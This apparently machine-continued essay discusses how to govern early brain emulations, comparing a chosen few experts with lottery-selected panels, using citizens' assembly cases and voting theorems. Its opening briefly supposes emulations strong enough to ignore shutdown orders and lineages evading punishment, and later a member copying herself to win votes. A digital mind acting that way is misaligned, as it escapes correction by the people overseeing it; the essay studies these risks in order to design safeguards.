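Laws would be better than promises as long as the government was stronger than the people it governed. Early emulations would be weaker than the government because they would run on other people's chips. Later ones might run the power stations and the police, and a court order to switch them off would then work only if they chose to obey it.

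Even a stronger government might struggle to punish copies who were willing to die for a shared goal. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goal or its creators. A court could, for example, confiscate the money a lineage was saving for its cause. But a lineage spread across several countries could survive anything one government did to it.

One way to keep the rules in force would be to ensure that no lineage was stronger than all the others combined. Each lineage would then have a reason to defend rules that protected it from the others, but might not have a reason to protect biological people. Shulman and Bostrom consider a different approach, in which most digital minds would be contented and want to uphold the rules, including the rules for designing the next generation. Humans would be safe because the strongest group wanted them to be. For emulations,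 this approach would again depend on choosing people with the right character and on their keeping it.

The most dependable enforcers might be copies that were regularly reset so that their commitment to the constitution never weakened. But they would be just as committed to any mistakes in it. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that remove the will to reverse them. If the first constitution denied copies the vote, for instance, the reset copies might still be enforcing that rule long after everyone else had come to think it unjust.

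## Should the templates be a chosen few or a representative panel?

A project could emulate five exceptional people, or a hundred ordinary people picked by lottery. Choosing decision-makers by lottery is called *sortition*. Athens used it in the fifth century BC, and several modern governments have used it to form *citizens' assemblies*, in which ordinary people study a question for weeks or months and then make recommendations.

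A group might make better decisions than anybody else and still have no right to make them for everyone. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but she still must get the patient's consent. Arguments for a chosen few are mostly about the quality of decisions, while arguments for a panel are about both quality and the right to decide.

### The case for a chosen few

Designing safety measures for an advanced AI would be highly skilled work. If one person in 10,000 could do it well, a random panel of 100 would have only a 1% chance of including anyone who could. Emulations would have plenty of time to study, but not everyone can become a first-rate researcher that way.

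Selectors could also investigate five people far more thoroughly than a hundred, and five people can settle a disagreement in a single conversation. Scanning them would cost less too. If each scan after the first cost tens of billions of dollars, as Schons estimates, a hundred templates would cost at least a trillion.

A project that began with a broad panel might not keep it, because the market could favour a few lineages. If a thousand lineages earned most of the wages, as Hanson expects, their templates would be about one in eight million of the people alive now. He thinks emulations would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and would discriminate against members of rarer lineages. A market would select for honesty only where it was profitable, and Caplan, writing on Econlib, expected employers to prefer docile workaholics. A project looking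 for people to trust with power would want neither this elite nor docile workaholics.

Althaus and Baumann argue that people given power by lottery would be exactly as likely to be malevolent as everyone else. That may be better than open competition, if competition favours ruthless people, but they argue that good selection could do better still. The case for a chosen few therefore depends heavily on how well selectors can detect bad character.

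### What a few people would miss

Five AI researchers who trained at similar universities might all assume that everybody wants to live for centuries, or that religious objections to copying a person will fade. They wouldn't notice the assumption, because no one in the group would question it.

Even a lottery will often leave minority views out of a small group. If 10% of the population holds some view, a random group of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including nobody who holds it. For a random group of 100, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Selectors who picked five people they admired would probably do worse than the lottery, since people often admire those who think as they do.

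The five would also lack the public's consent. Voters would have had no part in choosing these templates and, unlike with a president, might have no way to remove them.

### How citizens' assemblies work

Assembly organisers usually invite a large random sample of the population, then choose members from the volunteers, using quotas so that the group matches the population in features such as age, sex and region. This is called *stratified* selection. Involve's *3. Representative*, a British standard for assemblies, treats 40 members as essential and 100 as desirable.

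Ireland has the most influential record with citizens' assemblies. In 2016 its government set up an assembly of 99 citizens and an appointed chair, which spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) tracks how the members' opinions changed. Many began undecided, and opinion moved mostly towards a more liberal law. The assembly recommended letting parliament legislate for abortion, a parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and in 2018 voters removed the ban by 66% to 34%. Polls had shown a majority for change before the assembly met, so the assembly was not the only reason for the result, though its proposals were more liberal than most commentators had expected.

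France's climate convention was larger and had less effect. President Macron created it in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests, to find fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports that organisers generated 300,000 random phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and selected 190, of whom 159 became official participants. The participants produced 149 proposals over nine months, at a cost of €6.7 million.

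Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and his government reworked the rest into a bill. The government's own assessment found that the bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target. Parliament passed a climate law in July 2021. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

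A third case shows how much can depend on luck. The Irish Times' *Decriminalising illicit drugs for personal use recommended by Citizens' Assembly* (2024) reported that a 100-member Irish assembly made 36 recommendations on drugs, some against the advice of police and medical experts, and rejected legal cannabis by a single vote. If the public were evenly split, drawing a different hundred people would typically move the margin by about ten votes. An ordinary assembly disbands after it reports, and a government can convene another. If a project had emulated those members and left them in charge, one random draw might have settled the matter for centuries.

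### Most people decline

A lottery removes self-selection only if the people it picks agree to serve. Equality by Lot's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), a blog post about research by Vincent Jacquet, reports acceptance rates ranging from 1% in one American programme to 20% in the short events known as Deliberative Polls, with 7.4% in British Columbia. Bürgerrat's *How sortition works* describes a German assembly whose organisers expected 3% of those invited to accept, so they planned to draw 5,333 addresses to fill 160 places.

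The few people who agree to join a citizens' assembly differ from the majority who decline. Farrell and colleagues found that only 9% of the Irish members wanted to keep the abortion law as it was, compared with 23% of the public, although the assembly matched the population in age, sex, class and region. The researchers couldn't ask members about abortion until the third weekend, so some opinions may already have shifted. Organisers had excluded activists from both sides, but they had also told candidates that abortion was on the agenda, and the researchers suspect that conservatives who felt out of step with public debate stayed away. The polling company had such trouble finding willing people that it asked to offer incentives, according to IACL-AIDC Blog's *Ireland’s Citizens’ Assembly on Abortion as a Model for Democratic Change* (2018).

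Personality matters as well. In *Representative Personalities*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) studied an Austrian assembly that invited 14,999 people, and found that those who took part believed more strongly than other Austrians that they could control their lives. That belief might be useful in a weekend discussion, but it would be a worrying bias in people about to gain a great deal of control. A letter stressing that the organisers wanted different points of view attracted more volunteers than the standard letter, which asked for ideas, and narrowed the gap in this belief.

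Statisticians can correct part of the bias. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, estimate each volunteer's probability *q* of accepting an invitation, then choose volunteers with probability proportional to 1 ÷ *q*. Suppose that 5% of graduates accept and 2% of other people do. A graduate who volunteers gets a weight of 20 and a non-graduate gets 50, so everyone who received a letter had the same overall chance of a seat:

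5% × 20 = 2% × 50.

The correction works only for differences that organisers can measure. If manipulative people accept more often than others of the same age and education, the weights will not correct for it.

It also requires everyone to have some chance of accepting, and a destructive scan might reduce that chance to zero in whole communities, such as those whose religion forbids it. Even if the most reluctant people had one chance in 100,000 of accepting, the guarantee of nearly equal chances would require organisers to invite many times more than

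100 ÷ 0.00001 = 10 million people

to fill a panel of 100. A project might manage that if it had a whole country's help, but the people who accepted would still be very unusual.

Even with quotas, a small assembly can mirror the public in only a few respects, and somebody has to choose which, as The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* explains. Two sexes, three age groups, two levels of education and four regions make 48 combinations, or about two seats each on a panel of 100. Adding three religious groups makes 144 combinations, more than there are seats. Organisers can still match each feature separately, but a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may have hardly any young women.

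### One dangerous person in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of people would be dangerous with great power, and that a lottery really does draw from everyone. A single random template carries a 1% risk. A panel of 100 has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of including at least one dangerous person, but almost no chance of a dangerous majority if each member keeps one vote. The same sum gives the panel a 63% chance of including somebody from any particular group that makes up 1% of the population. Drawing more people brings in rare viewpoints and rare dangers at the same rate.

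| Size of random panel | At least one dangerous member | Dangerous majority with one vote each | Dangerous majority if dangerous members can add voting copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | practically never | 63% |

The last column shows how copying could undo the panel's advantage. A dangerous member who made 100 copies of herself would have 101 votes against the other 99. The panel would then be 63 times as risky as a single random template. The other members could make copies too, but whoever could get the most computers would have the most votes. A panel is therefore safer only under a rule such as one vote per lineage.

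A single member could also do harm without a majority, for instance by stealing saved states. Requiring ten members to agree before anyone could open them would help prevent this, because the chance that a random panel of 100 includes ten dangerous people is about 1 in 13 million. But requiring unanimity for the panel's daily business would let one dangerous member block every decision until she got what she wanted.

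Self-selection would worsen these odds. If dangerous people were three times as likely as others to accept a place, they would make up about 3% of the volunteers instead of 1%, and the chance that a panel of 100 included at least one would rise to about 95%. A dangerous majority would still be extremely unlikely. A panel can function well with a few bad members, provided that they can't multiply or act alone.

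### Would a panel make better decisions?

The oldest mathematical argument for large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his *jury theorem* in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing it. If *n* is an odd number of voters, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

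C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every *k* from (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 up to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it approaches zero.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
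| 70% | 84% | over 99.99% |

Five experts who are each right 70% of the time do as well as 101 ordinary people who are each right 55% of the time. On a technical question that misleads most people, the larger group would do much worse than the experts, and worse than a coin toss.

Independence matters as much as ability. If 101 copies of a person who is right 55% of the time all voted alike, their majority would also be right 55% of the time, so copying an expert wouldn't make the verdict more accurate. Members of a real panel also hear the same witnesses and talk to each other, which makes their errors less independent than Condorcet's jury theorem requires. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, so it may apply to whether a safety measure will work, but it is much less clear that it applies to how much of the future should belong to emulations.

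Lu Hong and Scott Page made a different argument in 2004. In their model, each member of a group searches for solutions in their own way and tries to improve on the best one the group has found so far. They assumed that nobody always finds the best solution alone, and that whenever a group is stuck on a worse one, somebody in the population can improve it. Under these and some technical conditions, a large enough random group from a large population will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the individually best solvers.

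The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem was trivial and that people were misusing it. If somebody can always make the next improvement, a random group large enough to include everyone needed is bound to reach the best solution. She also argued that a computer experiment published with the theorem showed a familiar benefit of randomness in a search rather than a benefit of diversity.

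The proof also assumes a population with many identical solvers, so the team of the "best" consists of copies of the same solver. Suppose Ann finds a plan worth 90 out of 100, and only Bela, whose own plans are worth 60, can see how to fix its flaw. A hundred copies of Ann would stay at 90, while Ann and Bela together would reach 100. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against a team of five different experts, but a good one against running a whole project on a single lineage. It doesn't show that the other members need to be ordinary citizens, since Bela might be an expert in another field.

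The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses both theorems to defend democracy. In *Democratic Reason* (2012), she argues that a group's variety of perspectives can matter more than its members' individual ability, and that a lottery is a good way to preserve that variety when there are too many people for everyone to take part. Thompson's objection weakens the mathematical part of this argument. Landemore could still reply that governments rarely know in advance which perspectives a problem will require, and so can't choose the right experts. That reply seems more convincing for deciding how emulations should share the world with biological people than for designing a computer chip.

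### Who gave the panel its authority?

Even if a representative panel of emulations made excellent decisions, the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a lottery wouldn't give it the right to make them for everyone else. People outside an assembly have not heard the evidence or taken part in the discussion, so if it decides for them, they have to defer blindly to strangers. A panel also doesn't have people's permission just because it resembles them. One with the right number of farmers may still do something that most farmers would refuse.

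Landemore thinks assemblies chosen by lot can legitimately represent people, partly because everyone has an equal chance of serving. She and some other theorists would pair an assembly with a referendum, and real cases mostly support that combination. In Ireland, voters had the final say on abortion, and the result publicly showed that most of them agreed with the assembly. Members of the French convention voted against putting most of their measures to a referendum, and Giraudet and colleagues, who include Landemore, found that the convention failed to win much support from the wider public. However, Bechtold and colleagues note that Irish voters have since rejected proposals from a later assembly.

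Public consent would be harder to obtain for an emulated panel. At 1,000 times human speed, the French convention's seven main sessions, each three days long, would take half an hour. The public could not follow the discussion as it happened, and the longer it continued, the less the panel would resemble the people it had come from. Some theorists say that an assembly shows what the public would think if it had time to study the question, but nobody could check that claim for a panel that had discussed the question for 200 subjective years.

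An emulated panel would affect people in other countries too. Ireland's voters could authorise a change to their own constitution, but they couldn't authorise a group of emulated Irish citizens to decide the future of Brazil. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states, which gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy. The EU panel shows that people from many countries can deliberate together, but it could only advise a body that already had some authority over all of them.

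No such body exists for the world. If seats followed population, a world panel of 100 would have about 18 people from India and probably nobody from Ireland. Some governments might refuse to take part or might pressure their citizens on how to vote. Slugger O'Toole's *What a genuine citizens’ assembly needs* (2026), discussing a proposed assembly on Irish unity, argues that an assembly has no legitimacy if a whole community stays away, and that unionists would stay away if its purpose presumed that Northern Ireland will leave the United Kingdom. People who think nobody should build emulations would have a similar reason to boycott a panel already made up of them.

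### Disagreement about good values

Selectors can reject sadists without settling much moral philosophy, because nearly everyone agrees that sadism is bad. Choosing people for good values is much more contentious. One selector may want a template who obeys the law even when she thinks it is wrong, and another may want someone who would break it to prevent suffering. They may also disagree about whether animals matter as much as people, or whether deleting a copy is killing.

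Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *moral parliament*, which Bostrom described in 2009, is a way to act without first deciding which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely one thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates then bargain and vote.

Suppose 60 delegates care mainly about running emulations fast, and slightly prefer to allow the deletion of copies. The other 40 care mainly about forbidding deletion, and slightly prefer to run the emulations slowly. Under simple majority rule, the 60 would win both votes. Bostrom's delegates instead behave as if a lottery would decide each vote, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The 60 would therefore fear a 40% chance of losing on speed, and would offer to forbid deletion in return for the other side's support, so each group would get what it cared about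 most. The lottery is never actually held. The option with the most votes wins, so an option that only one delegate supports can't win by luck.

This works for imaginary delegates because we can stipulate what they believe. An emulated panel would know the real rule, so its majority would have less reason to bargain. The project could hold a genuine lottery, but then a 1% minority would occasionally get its way on something irreversible. It could instead require a larger majority for irreversible decisions, which would also give the 60 a reason to bargain.

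Somebody would also have to decide how many seats each view gets. The moral parliament was designed for one person who is unsure what is right, and who can assign seats using her own estimates of how likely each view is to be right. A project acting for the public would have no such estimates. It could assign seats by how many people hold each view, but popularity is poor evidence of truth, and most people's moral views don't match any single theory. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of lineages to dominate politics among emulations, with high lobbying costs. A permanent moral parliament of emulated people might bargain mainly over its members' power.

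### Combining experts and lotteries

A project could draw candidates by lottery and then reject those with clear signs of dark traits. If 1% of candidates were dangerous, a panel of 100 drawn without screening would have a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous person. The test in the earlier example, which caught 80% of unsafe people, would reduce that chance to about 20%, while a test that caught only 30% would reduce it to 54%. The project could apply its quotas after the screening, so that replacements came from the same groups as the people rejected. This would make it harder for screeners to remove people with inconvenient opinions.

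An emulation project could combine experts and ordinary citizens, reserving a third of its places for the experts. The Irish convention that preceded the 2015 vote for same-sex marriage had a similar split, with 33 politicians and 66 randomly selected citizens, according to *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*. In the emulation project, experts might persuade the citizens more often than the reverse, but they couldn't win a vote without citizens' support. This design would still need ordinary people to agree to be scanned.

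*Experts answerable to a panel.* The project could instead emulate a few skilled people and let a larger panel set their goals, question them and stop their work. The panel could consist of ordinary people who had not been emulated and who served for a few months, as members of citizens' assemblies do. Far more people would agree to serve than to undergo a destructive scan, and no member could copy herself. Replacing members regularly would also keep the panel similar to the public and limit the damage from one unlucky draw.

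The French convention worked somewhat like this, with lawyers and technical experts turning the citizens' ideas into detailed proposals. Giraudet and colleagues found that the organisers strongly influenced how members saw the issues, but that members kept real freedom of choice and, for example, removed a carbon tax from the agenda. Members received rough estimates of how much each measure would cut emissions only days before the final vote. Emulated experts could unintentionally leave a panel equally unprepared by working faster than its members could read.

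Of these designs, expert templates who answer to a changing panel of biological people look best for the first emulations, provided the emulations run slowly enough for the panel to supervise them. Even then, the panel couldn't give itself authority over other countries or stop a controller who ignored it.
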